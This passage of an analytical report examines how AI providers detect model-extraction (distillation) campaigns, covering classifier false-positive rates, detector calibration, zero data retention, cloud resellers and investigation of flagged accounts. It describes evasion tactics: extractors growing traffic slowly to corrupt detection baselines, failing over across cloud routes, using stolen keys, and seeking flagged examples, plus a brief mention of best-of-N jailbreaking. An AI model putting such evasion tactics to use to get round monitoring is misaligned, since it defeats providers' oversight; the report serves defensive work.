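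A detector can also make the same error on many customers at once. Suppose a popular coding tool releases an update that adds "explain your reasoning before each edit" to every prompt, and the detector mistakes this for an attempt to extract reasoning. It would start flagging thousands of unrelated accounts on the same afternoon, which looks like a coordinated campaign. If the provider compares the flagged prompts before acting, it will find the tool's wording in all of them.

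A second detector helps less when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If two detectors each wrongly flag 3% of honest requests, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 0.09% of them. If the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, that figure rises to 1.5%.

### What Anthropic's figure of 0.1% measures

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced measures that, on early evidence, had cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. One measure is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to obtain Claude's protected reasoning. Its stated false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) and a Chinese news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026).

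Neither news report gives the unit, but the rate is most likely per request. In Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback* lists "reasoning_extraction" among the reasons for refusing a request, and defines it as asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. A classifier that applies this definition judges one request at a time.

It is still unclear which requests Anthropic used as the denominator. Suppose Claude receives 10 million legitimate requests, and 20,000 of them ask for reasoning in a way that somewhat resembles extraction. If the rate covers all legitimate requests, the classifier could wrongly refuse up to 10,000, and these might be half of the 20,000. If Anthropic measured the rate only on the 20,000, the classifier would wrongly refuse at most 20 of them. A tutoring company that always asks for written reasoning could therefore be refused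 far more often in the first case. If the figure were instead the share of refusals that were mistakes, it would measure something different.

Anthropic's other pages don't resolve this. In its developer documentation, Anthropic justifies charging for these refusals by saying it measures "low volumes of false positives" for them. On its support site, it describes the false-positive rates for biology, distillation and frontier model development as its "lowest" compared with its other safety classifiers, but doesn't say what it counted.

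Even if 0.1% is the ceiling across all legitimate requests, the classifier's errors are probably correlated. According to 许, the classifier has blocked attempts to make Claude write its reasoning inside particular text tags. Many honest customers also use tags so that a program can separate an explanation from a final answer. If the classifier flagged one customer's template as an extraction attempt, most of that customer's batch could fail while other customers were unaffected.

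The figure covers only requests for hidden reasoning, so it doesn't measure how often Anthropic wrongly suspects customers who collect only final answers. It also doesn't measure how often Anthropic wrongly bans accounts. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of the start of a campaign, but gives no error rate for those closures. It says the accounts at risk of a ban are those with recurring extraction attempts. If "recurring" means a fixed number of refused requests, heavy users would again be most at risk.

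### What the other published rates measure

Anthropic has published a more precisely described figure for a different system, which looks for misuse in general, not only extraction. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe asking Claude to judge the safety of each conversation right after it answers. On the model Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Both rates are measured per conversation.

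The 1% rate comes from a comparison with a stronger classifier. If both systems wrongly suspect the same harmless conversation, the test counts that as a success, so the rate measures disagreement between two detectors and may understate the real error rate. A rate of 1% per conversation would be far too high for automatic bans. It is more reasonable for the use Zhang and colleagues describe, in which each assessment includes a priority score for human review and the system works alongside other detectors.

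Liu reports that the batch-comparison method wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless batches, with 1,500 questions in each batch. It caught every batch that consisted entirely of extraction, 94% of those with one extraction question in ten, and 59% of those with one in twenty. Six older methods wrongly flagged 7% to 17% of harmless batches in the same test, so Liu's method looks better than its predecessors.

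However, the harmless batches were unusually easy to recognize as harmless. Liu trained the detector on four-fifths of each set of normal questions, such as film reviews or news articles, and drew the harmless test batches at random from the remaining fifth. The test batches therefore closely resembled the training data. At a real provider, a harmless batch may come from a new customer, such as a law firm, whose questions are unlike any in the training data.

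Liu set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from harmless comparisons, which should produce false alarms about 5% of the time. The actual rate was much lower, likely because the threshold came from scores of single comparisons, whereas each test score was an average of 20. Single scores vary more, so their 95th percentile is higher than that of averages.

In Khilar's re-test on real chat traffic, the false alarm rate was 11.6% instead of 1%, but the method could still tell campaigns from ordinary traffic. When Khilar used the correct labels to set the threshold afterwards for exactly 1% false alarms, the method caught 58% of the maths campaigns, compared with 60% before. A provider wouldn't have those labels, so it would need another way to find that threshold in advance.

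The published rates are hard to compare directly, so the last column applies each one to an honest customer who sends 100,000 requests. This assumes that each request is a separate conversation and that the published rate holds for that customer.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Unit | Average false flags for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-extraction classifier (Radar Digital) | Below 0.1% | Probably a request | Up to 100 |
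| Self-assessment (Zhang and colleagues) | 1% | Conversation | 1,000 |
| Comparison of batches (Liu) | 0.3% | Batch of 1,500 questions | 0.2 |
| Two-scale test on later weeks (Khilar) | 1.8% | Week of traffic from a group of accounts | Depends on whether the customer's accounts are in the group it flags |

At a weekly false-alarm rate of 1.8%, a provider that monitored all its traffic as one population would get about one false alarm a year. If it instead divided a million accounts into 4,000 groups of 250, close to the size of the largest groups in Khilar's later test, it would get about 72 a week.

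### Calibrating on whole past weeks

Calibration means choosing the threshold so that false alarms occur as often as the provider intended. Khilar does it in four steps:

1. Take a past week with all its accounts and questions left together, and compare it with the four weeks before it.
2. Calculate the score that the detector would have given that week's traffic.
3. Repeat this for the previous eight weeks, or for every earlier week on record.
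4. Set the threshold so that only 1% of the past scores exceed it.

Drawing honest accounts at random from a year's records can produce any number of artificial test weeks, but it removes benign coordination, the tendency of honest accounts to send similar requests at the same time. Suppose a class of 30 students all ask about the same homework in March, and the year's records hold 50,000 accounts. An artificial week of 100 random accounts would contain, on average, 0.06 of those students. Two of them would almost never appear in the same artificial week, so the provider would set the threshold too low, and the next class to do its homework would set off the alarm.

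Drawing individual questions at random has the same effect, because it splits up each account's questions as well as the class. Testing honest accounts one at a time is no better for a detector that looks for groups. In all these tests, the detector makes few mistakes because the data no longer contains the situations that would cause them.

Thresholds also become less reliable as they age. When Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks, they raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of 1%. When he updated them using the previous eight weeks, the two-scale test's false alarm rate fell to 0.7% on the weeks he used for development, but his other detectors' rates still ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%.

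On the 17 later weeks, his three main detectors raised false alarms 1.8% to 1.9% of the time. The rate fell to between 0% and 1.3% when he used different software to turn the questions into points. He therefore advises providers to plan for about twice the intended false-alarm rate. For the provider with a million accounts, doubling a rate of 0.1% would mean about 2,000 false alarms and a precision of 18%.

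An allowance of twice the intended rate is meant for detectors that are already well calibrated, and Khilar's results don't guarantee that it will be enough elsewhere. On the same later weeks, the topic-volume scan had a rate of 1.5% in small groups but 11.3% in whole weekly populations. By his measure, honest accounts also became about twice as coordinated between the two periods he studied. A provider whose customers all start using AI agents in the same month could see a larger change.

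A false-alarm estimate can look more precise than it is when many of the test samples are related. In one experiment, a detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic. If the samples were independent, a common rule of thumb would put the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate at three divided by the number of samples, or 0.3%. But all 960 samples came from 24 weeks, and samples from the same week share homework deadlines and news events, so they aren't independent. Khilar divides by the number of weeks instead, which gives a limit of about 12%.

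An extractor can also corrupt the calibration by starting small and growing slowly over several weeks, so that its own traffic becomes part of the detector's baseline. Because the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, the extractor can control it once more than 1% of those scores come from its campaign. In Khilar's later weeks, this tactic cut the detection rate from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection, his most robust detector, and from 80% to 2% for the two-scale test.

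Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of old thresholds alongside the updated ones and investigating when they diverge. This is sensible, but a gap doesn't show who caused it, because honest customers' habits also change, which is why the old thresholds became outdated. The provider would have to check which accounts raised the scores.

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms. When Khilar's detectors could raise an alarm in any week, about a quarter of campaign-free runs produced at least one false alarm within 16 weeks, as expected from a weekly false-alarm rate of 1.8%. He also tried a rule that adds up evidence over time and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. With this rule, the two-scale test typically caught a maths campaign in its third week instead of its first. The data collected by then raised his small student model's score on school maths problems by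 12.7 percentage points, compared with 8.8 after one week. A provider that expects to ban accounts because of an alarm might well accept that delay.

### What a provider would have to publish

A customer who has just lost access can't do much with a figure like "below 0.1%". For outsiders to check it, the provider would have to publish at least the following:

- **The unit and the denominator.** "0.1% of all legitimate requests in September" is checkable, while "0.1% false positives" isn't. Bans need their own rate, per account.
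- **How it decided which cases were legitimate.** If the provider counts a false positive only when a customer appeals successfully, everyone who gives up and moves to another provider counts as an extractor.
- **Who was in the test.** The provider should give the dates and the mix of customers, including how many ran batch jobs, evaluations or research projects, and whether it kept whole weeks together or drew cases at random.
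- **The detection rate at the same threshold.** A detector that never raises an alarm has a false-positive rate of zero.
- **The number of independent cases.** By the rule of thumb above, a claim of "below 0.1%" needs about 3,000 independent cases without a single error. A million requests from 40 customers may not be enough.
- **How the errors were distributed.** An average of 0.1% could mean that every customer lost one request in 1,000, or that one customer in 1,000 lost everything.
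- **The number of alarms and the results of review.** These give precision directly, without a guess at the base rate.

The provider could estimate much of this from two samples. It could run its detector for an ordinary month on 3,000 customers whose business it has verified, including many heavy users. The share it flags would give an estimate of the false-positive rate per account, although a few of these customers might really be extracting. It could also fully investigate 200 randomly chosen flagged accounts to estimate precision. If 62 were extracting, the estimate would be 31%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

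Publishing the exact threshold would help extractors stay just below it, so a provider has a fair reason to keep it private. Publishing the unit, the test population and the error rates would help them much less. An outside auditor could check the threshold and individual decisions under a confidentiality agreement, and report whether the published error rates are right.

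## Monitoring customers whose data is not kept

A provider needs records to measure its error rates or check an alarm, but it has very few for some customers. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after responding, apart from a few stated exceptions. Khilar's monitor, for example, would have no past questions to compare with new ones.

### Who asks for zero retention, and who gets it

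Hospitals, banks and law firms often hold information they are not allowed to show to outsiders. Anthropic heard from more than 100 organisations, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. If an outside company starts storing their data, they may also have to notify all their own customers and update contracts.

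The ARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, considers zero data retention (ZDR) generally more appropriate for sensitive information. It warns that a provider's abuse-monitoring logs may still hold prompts for about 30 days, and that human moderators may read them.

Customers usually need approval for ZDR. Anthropic grants it through its sales team, one organisation at a time, according to its *API and data retention*. OpenAI requires customers to get prior approval and accept extra conditions, and makes them responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies. Microsoft has eligibility criteria for its equivalent, which is called modified abuse monitoring. Amazon is the least demanding, since its cloud customers can turn off retention themselves for most models.

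ZDR also does not cover every service. Anthropic's version excludes uploaded files, the web console and batch jobs, whose data it keeps for 29 days. OpenAI keeps batch data until the customer deletes it. A bank that wants to process a million documents without leaving a stored copy must therefore send them as ordinary requests, and on Claude it gives up the half-price batch rate. Its traffic then looks to the provider like a script running all night on the ordinary API.

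### What five companies store

| Company | Stored by default | What the privacy option removes | Rule for the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts and answers in abuse logs, up to 30 days | ZDR and modified abuse monitoring both keep content out of the logs | OpenAI may withdraw either option for particular models and customers, after written notice |
| Anthropic | Unclear, probably 30 days | ZDR stops storage once the answer is returned | 30 days for all Fable and Mythos models, with temporary exemptions |
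| Google Cloud | Prompts that a classifier finds suspicious, up to 90 days | A negotiated master agreement removes this logging | 30 days according to the documentation, 60 according to the contract |
| Microsoft (models it hosts, including OpenAI's) | Samples of suspicious traffic for human review, no period given | Modified abuse monitoring ends storage and human review | No general retention rule; Claude's strongest models follow Anthropic's |
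| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model | The "none" setting stops all storage of content | 30 days for Fable models, with possible review by Amazon staff |

Both of OpenAI's options keep content out of the abuse logs, but ZDR also prevents a customer from saving past responses on OpenAI's servers for its own use.

Anthropic's default data retention policy is ambiguous. According to its documentation, the company doesn't retain conversations by default, except with its strongest models, but the setting that turns on 30-day retention is labelled "Standard data retention". A customer without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement should probably assume that Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days.

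On Google Cloud, a customer has to change several settings to get zero data retention. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, some Gemini models store cached data for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off. Customers who have Gemini consult Google Maps can't avoid 30 days of storage.

### What the provider still has

Even with zero data retention (ZDR), a provider knows who pays, how much they use and when. OpenAI lists account information, billing, usage statistics and other metadata as "system data", separate from customer content. It also describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from content, so it apparently keeps those too. Anthropic explicitly says it keeps its safety classifiers' results for ZDR customers.

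The exceptions for content differ much more. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them. Anthropic's exception is far broader. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years, and it may keep data when the law requires it.

The two-year exception can expose an honest customer's data, but it can also help clear that customer of suspicion. Suppose a hospital with ZDR sends 100,000 requests a day, and a detector that can trigger the exception wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Anthropic could then keep up to 100 pieces of patient correspondence a day. Those records would also show a reviewer that the hospital was only summarising discharge letters. A customer suspected because of its volume or network addresses may have no flagged sessions, and so no such records.

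### The 2026 rules for the strongest models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on November 9. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes Anthropic's prediction, in a risk report, that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

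Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, each of which may look harmless alone, and hopes that one succeeds.

OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). Prompts and answers stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, and the customer gets the full details. The rollout began on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

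OpenAI also reserves the right to impose two stronger measures on customers with ZDR or modified abuse monitoring. Under "Private Retention", it stores their content in encrypted logs that its staff don't read unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", staff may read content that a classifier flags as a possible breach of OpenAI's policies or the customer's contract. The contract forbids extraction, so content flagged as possible extraction would qualify. But OpenAI may impose Safety Retention only where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and it's unclear whether copying a model counts. OpenAI must also give written notice first, which would let an extractor finish early or move elsewhere.

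Google Cloud's "Advanced AI" category covers outside companies' strongest models, including every version of Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* gives a retention period of up to 30 days, while the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allows 60. The addendum overrides other terms where they conflict, so a careful customer should plan for 60. Some model makers allow exemptions for approved projects.

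These rules cover the models that extractors want most. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But Anthropic's explanations of its rule discuss jailbreaks, espionage and data extortion rather than extraction. For now, eligible companies can use Fable without retention in their own internal applications while Anthropic builds a permanent alternative.

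### Which detection steps still work

| Step | With full ZDR | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Checks while answering | Works | Classify or refuse each request as it arrives |
| Counters and metadata | Works | Track requests, tokens, times, models, keys and network addresses |
| Comparison across weeks | Partly | Compare volumes and classifier results, but not questions |
| Linking accounts by content | Mostly fails | Search for wording it already knows from other campaigns |
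| Human reading of prompts | Fails, apart from the exceptions | Read flagged sessions, where the agreement lets the provider keep them |
| Review after an appeal | Depends on the customer | Consider whatever evidence the customer sends |

Not keeping data affects checks on incoming requests the least. Anthropic continues to apply its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to customers who use Fable without retention. A request in a long conversation normally includes the earlier turns, so a classifier has a good deal of context. It can also inspect any thinking blocks, the encrypted records of reasoning that customers send back. It doesn't have access to the same customer's next conversation or to conversations from other accounts.

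A provider can recognise known campaigns by checking requests live, even when it doesn't keep the customer's data. Once Anthropic had learned Alibaba's fixed prompt from accounts whose data it keeps, it could look for the same wording in each zero-data-retention (ZDR) request and record only whether it appeared. A campaign that used ZDR accounts from the start, with a prompt nobody had seen before, would be much harder to discover.

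Of the nine traffic signals described earlier, five need no stored content:

- volume
- a fast switch to a new model
- synchronised timing
- shared payment or network details
- false identity or location

The provider can also measure concentration on valuable skills and requests for step-by-step reasoning if it keeps running totals of its classifiers' results. But without stored data, it loses most of its ability to find an unfamiliar template shared by several accounts, or to notice that an account's questions systematically cover a whole subject.

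Some signals are still available when a customer's data is not kept, including false identity, which is one of the stronger ones. But without content, the provider can't easily tell an extractor from a student using a borrowed account, or someone using a stolen key from a busy customer.

ZDR can therefore leave an extractor undetected and an innocent customer unable to clear itself. A stored prompt is often the quickest way for a suspected customer to prove its innocence. Under ZDR, only the customer can supply one, so a customer that kept no logs has no prompts to send. OpenAI promises only that on appeal it "may reassess" a decision in the light of new information. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports the view of Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, that zero retention moves the burden of collecting evidence to the customer.

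No company has published how much extraction passes through ZDR accounts. Extractors probably rarely obtain ZDR in their own name, since a fraudster with a disposable email address would have to persuade a sales team. Stolen keys are a more likely route. Anthropic reports thefts of enterprise customers' credentials and says they are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. If a thief used a bank's ZDR key for extraction, the provider would keep no record of the prompts, and the remaining evidence would be an increase in the bank's bill.

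### A law firm flagged on metadata alone

Suppose a law firm with zero data retention (ZDR) normally sends 3,000 requests a day. A court gives it ten days to review 600,000 documents and decide which ones the other side may see. The firm hires a contractor with offices in Belfast and Cape Town, creates new API keys and sends 60,000 requests a day, around the clock.

The provider's system raises an alarm because the account's volume has risen twentyfold and its requests now come from two new countries. The classifiers have flagged nothing, so the provider has no text from the account to review.

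How worried should the reviewer be? Suppose extractors are using one ZDR account in 10,000, counting stolen keys. Suppose also that this pattern appears in 30% of those accounts and in 0.3% of honest ones. It then multiplies the odds of extraction by 100, which raises the probability from 0.01% to about 1%. The alarm deserves a question to the customer, but it comes nowhere near justifying a ban. (All these figures are invented.)

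The firm's requests average 6,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens, as one would expect if the model reads a document and returns a label. An extractor collecting reasoning or code would want longer answers. But short answers don't rule out extraction, because rubric grading of the kind DeepSeek wanted might also produce them.

With an ordinary customer, the reviewer could read 20 prompts, find emails and contracts in them, and close the case within minutes. The law firm can't paste its clients' privileged documents into a support ticket. It can name the contractor, send the court's timetable and give the number of documents it processed each hour, which the provider can compare with its billing records. If a thief had sent the requests, the firm would probably reply that it had no such job. In either case, the reviewer would learn more from one email than from further analysis of the metadata.

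If the alarm comes on the eighth day, the provider can also gather evidence without storing any documents. A classifier could label each of the remaining 120,000 requests as document review or something else and save only the totals. If 119,000 were document review, the provider would have good evidence that the customer is now reviewing documents. It would know less about the first 480,000 requests, but it would be strange for an extraction campaign to switch to document review overnight.

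Microsoft's rules come closest to describing what happens next. Microsoft typically gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. It may ask customers with modified abuse monitoring to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of future throttling or suspension. The law firm might have to refuse, because it may have no right to let Microsoft staff read its clients' papers. A reviewer should not treat that refusal as a sign of guilt, since a firm with a duty of confidentiality would refuse whether or not it was extracting a model.

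### When a cloud company sells the model

Many businesses buy access to Claude or GPT models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company then has the customer's registration and payment details, and often the only stored copy of the customer's prompts.

How much the model's maker sees depends on which product the customer bought. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf, while Anthropic is the processor on Claude Platform on AWS. Google Cloud has one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. On Microsoft's platform, OpenAI can't see the prompts sent to its models, but Anthropic processes those sent to Claude.

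The rules for Bedrock changed within months. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and allow human review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon no longer shares content with model makers, but keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days and does any human review itself. Google's documentation still includes instructions for Fable 5 customers to enable sharing with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's documentation the data stays with Google, so at least one of the two is out of date.

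Amazon's new arrangement protects customers better, but it leaves the prompts with Amazon, while Anthropic is the one that knows what recent extraction campaigns look like. For older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, Amazon doesn't keep the content either. Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default for other companies' models, except those under its stricter rules. When no one keeps the content, monitoring can rely only on live checks and account records.

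An extractor can exploit this separation. Suppose an operator has 300 accounts with Anthropic, 300 on Bedrock and 300 on Google Cloud. Anthropic detects and bans the first 300, and the operator's software moves their work to the other 600. To Anthropic, the campaign appears to have ended. The three US agencies describe this kind of automated failover between access routes, and recommend that model makers, cloud companies and aggregators correlate what they see.

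Anthropic and the cloud companies could do some of this without exchanging prompts. Anthropic could tell the cloud companies which payment cards and prompt templates a campaign used, and the companies could search for matches. Alternatively, the model's maker can supply a detector for the cloud company to run where the data is stored. Google describes something similar for its Advanced AI category, where both Google and the model makers analyse the logs with automated tools. Neither method helps much if the cloud company's customer is a reseller with thousands of users behind one account. Google's addendum covers some of these cases by requiring its resale partners to impose equivalent duties on their customers.

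### Ways to keep evidence without exposing it

A provider can keep the text for a short time and restrict who may open it, as Anthropic does for Covered Models. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations, and when an approved reviewer opens a flagged one, a tamper-proof log records it. This approach preserves the most evidence, both for finding an extraction campaign and for clearing an innocent customer. It still doesn't suit a law firm whose clients never agreed to let anyone else hold their documents.

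Thirty days of retention is also too short for some purposes. Khilar's monitor needs data from the current week and the four before it, or 35 days. If a customer is banned on day 25 and appeals on day 40, the provider may have already deleted the prompts that would have cleared it, unless it kept them because of a flag or an investigation.

The provider could instead keep only statistics derived from the text. It might record that 98% of an account's requests were document review, or store a hash of each question. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and identical questions produce identical hashes, so the provider could still count an evaluation team's distinct questions. One Anthropic feature briefly keeps hashes and token counts, and Anthropic already treats it as compatible with zero data retention (ZDR).

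Hashes have weaknesses. Changing a single word changes the whole hash, so an evaluation team that puts the date in every prompt would appear to ask new questions in every run. Hashes also don't hide short, predictable questions well, because someone with access to the hashes could hash every likely question and look for a match. Mixing in a secret key and destroying it after a month would reduce that risk.

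Statistics can also reveal more than a customer expects. If a provider recorded that a bank's mergers team had begun asking about one small mining company, that record could be valuable even if no prompts were stored. Recording broad categories is safer, and they are enough to tell document review from programming.

The most popular solution among large companies is to let the customer hold the logs. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is rolling out in phases, can store monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and send any flags directly to the customer, without requiring review by an Anthropic employee.

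That works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank that wants to know if a thief has its key or an employee is building malware. But if the customer is the one copying the model, Anthropic's flag goes to the suspect, who also controls the evidence. The announcement doesn't list extraction among the signals or describe what Anthropic would learn from a flag. OpenAI's version suits extraction better in this respect, because OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity and can act on them.

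Customers could also delete or alter the logs they hold. If the provider kept a keyed hash of each exchange, it could later check whether a log the customer produced matched the original exchange. A missing record would still be ambiguous, since companies also lose logs for innocent reasons.

If these measures can't settle a serious case, an audit could help. The contract would let an independent auditor read the customer's logs, on the customer's premises and under a duty of confidentiality, and report only whether the requests matched the stated purpose. In the law firm's case, the provider could choose 200 of the 600,000 request numbers at random, so that the firm couldn't select only innocent ones. If all 200 turned out to be document review, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of the requests were anything else. An audit is too slow and expensive for routine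 alarms, and the firm might need its clients' consent even though the auditor is bound by confidentiality.

Finally, providers can check customers more carefully before granting ZDR. In the law firm example, if better checks reduced the share of ZDR accounts used for extraction from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, an account that set off the same alarm would have only a 0.1% chance of being used for extraction. Identity checks don't require anyone to read a prompt, but they can't prevent key theft or stop a real company from breaking its contract. They also put unaffiliated researchers and lawyers who work alone at a disadvantage, although a lawyer who works alone owes clients the same confidentiality as a firm of 2,000.

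## Investigating a flagged customer

When only about 31% of a detector's flags are correct, as in the earlier example, most of the flagged accounts belong to honest customers, so the provider has to find out what an account is doing before banning it. It makes sense to start with checks that need nothing from the customer, then ask the customer about anything still unexplained.

Suppose a tutoring company sells a homework app built on a provider's API. It usually sends 12,000 requests a day, then starts sending 20,000. A detector flags the account because many of the new requests are for fully worked solutions to competition maths problems.

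### Confirm who the customer is

The reviewer first checks the company register, the website, the payment card and any linked accounts. The tutoring company has traded for six years and pays with its own card, so it is a real business that can answer questions, but it could still be copying the model.

Anthropic can require identity verification when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that don't comply. Some customers fail this check. Passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, because intermediaries recruit people to complete identity checks for someone else.

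The reviewer also has to decide whether the account belongs to a larger operation. Anthropic tries to trace groups of proxy accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time, but different operators can share accounts. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and one proxy network that Anthropic described in February mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests across more than 20,000 accounts. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed only parts of one campaign to people associated with Moonshot and published no hard evidence.

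Weak links between accounts matter more when a provider bans whole networks. OpenAI described its enforcement in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI bans thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands. If it banned 20,000 accounts in a week and 1% were linked by mistake, 200 honest customers would lose access.

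### Compare the traffic with the declared use

Next, the reviewer divides the traffic by key, prompt template, network address and time of day. About 12,000 of the tutoring company's daily requests arrive mainly between 4 and 10 p.m., contain spelling mistakes and follow the school curriculum. The other 8,000 arrive evenly through the day and night. The reviewer can set the first group aside and concentrate on the second.

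This comparison can show that some of the traffic doesn't fit the business, but not why. The declared use may be out of date. A company that wrote "customer support" on a form two years ago may have since added a coding tool.

The reviewer should read a random sample of the account's requests as well as the flagged ones. At 20,000 requests a day, the tutoring company sends 600,000 a month, and a detector might flag 600 of them. Someone who reads only those 600 will think the account is very suspicious, although those requests make up 0.1% of its traffic. If the customer has zero data retention, the provider may have no random sample to read.

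### Look for a leaked key

The unexplained traffic may come from someone using the customer's stolen API key. According to Cornelißen's summary of Anthropic's findings, keys are most often stolen after legitimate customers accidentally expose them in public code, app packages, software containers or chatbots. Thieves search systematically for exposed keys. One criminal in Anthropic's September report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for secrets that developers had left in the code. In another case, an attacker used a stolen AI key for about three weeks.

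Criminals also steal API keys with malware. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) analysed data that criminals had stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released in August, and found dozens of valid API keys in plain text. He also describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for use he hadn't authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud.

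An API key has probably leaked if it suddenly gets heavy use from unfamiliar network addresses while the customer's normal traffic continues. The provider can test this by asking the customer to replace the key. If the suspicious requests stop and the normal ones continue under the new key, whoever sent the suspicious ones probably had only the old key.

The test isn't conclusive, because a customer who was extracting could stop and blame a thief. The timing of the complaint helps, because a customer who disputed the bill before anyone mentioned extraction is more believable than one who reported a theft only afterwards.

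*False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a company that used OpenAI's models to write reports from a database and analyse marketing images. The company says it noticed $100 of unexpected use early, replaced its key and restricted access to its own network addresses. OpenAI banned the account for "Distillation" a week later. At one cent per request, a thief could have made 10,000 requests for $100. That is more than three times the number that measurably improved Khilar's student model, so the thief could have done some real extraction.

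OpenAI could check whether the flagged requests ended when the company replaced the key. If they continued from the company's own addresses, a leaked key wouldn't explain them. The post doesn't include those details.

A leaked key doesn't free the customer from all responsibility, because Section D.5 of Anthropic's Commercial Terms makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, as Cornelißen notes. But careless handling of a key calls for a different response from deliberate copying.

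### Separate the customer from its users

All 8,000 unexplained requests came through the tutoring company's own servers, so a stolen API key is unlikely. Someone may instead be misusing the app. A subscriber could write a program that imitates a student, sends maths problems all day and saves the answers.

In *Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer dima7711 describes an iPhone app for chatting with AI models. OpenAI banned the app for "Distillation" on September 27. Each request from the app carried a code calculated with a secret, so that the developer's server could reject requests from other programs. The server also limited how fast anyone could send requests. The developer argued that these protections should make distillation through the app impossible in principle.

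The code shows that a request came from the app or from someone who had obtained its secret, but not what the person did with the answer. Rate limits also do little against an operator with many app accounts.

The developer asked OpenAI for examples of the flagged requests, or their approximate times, so that he could find and block an abusive user. This was sensible, because OpenAI knew which requests it had flagged and the developer knew which users had sent them. But an extractor would also want examples, since they show what the detector catches. OpenAI could have supplied the times without explaining why it had flagged those requests.

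Some customers' whole business is passing on other people's requests. One account in Anthropic's September report was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One conversation produced a grant application for poxvirus research, and someone reading it would naturally have taken the account holder for a virologist. Kirk describes a larger service, Poison Claude, with nearly 900 active users.

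The people who write the prompts may not know which model is answering. DeepSeek relayed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, probably without their knowledge, and the relayed material included a technology company's internal documents. A reviewer may therefore find a company's confidential plans in flagged traffic even if the company didn't send them to Claude, and the provider shouldn't ban the company's own account on that basis.

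The provider can ask an intermediary what data it stores and who buys that data. An honest app developer can close an abusive user's account, but a relay operator who saves the exchanges to train a model is the extractor. OpenAI's usage policies that were due to take effect on November 20 require intermediaries to get OpenAI's approval, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026).

In the tutoring example, the app labels each request with an anonymous code for the subscriber who sent it. Six subscribers, who all joined in the same week, sent 7,000 of the 8,000 unexplained requests. The company can close their accounts and watch for replacements. The remaining 1,000 requests have no subscriber code because one of the company's own programs sent them.

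### Ask for an explanation

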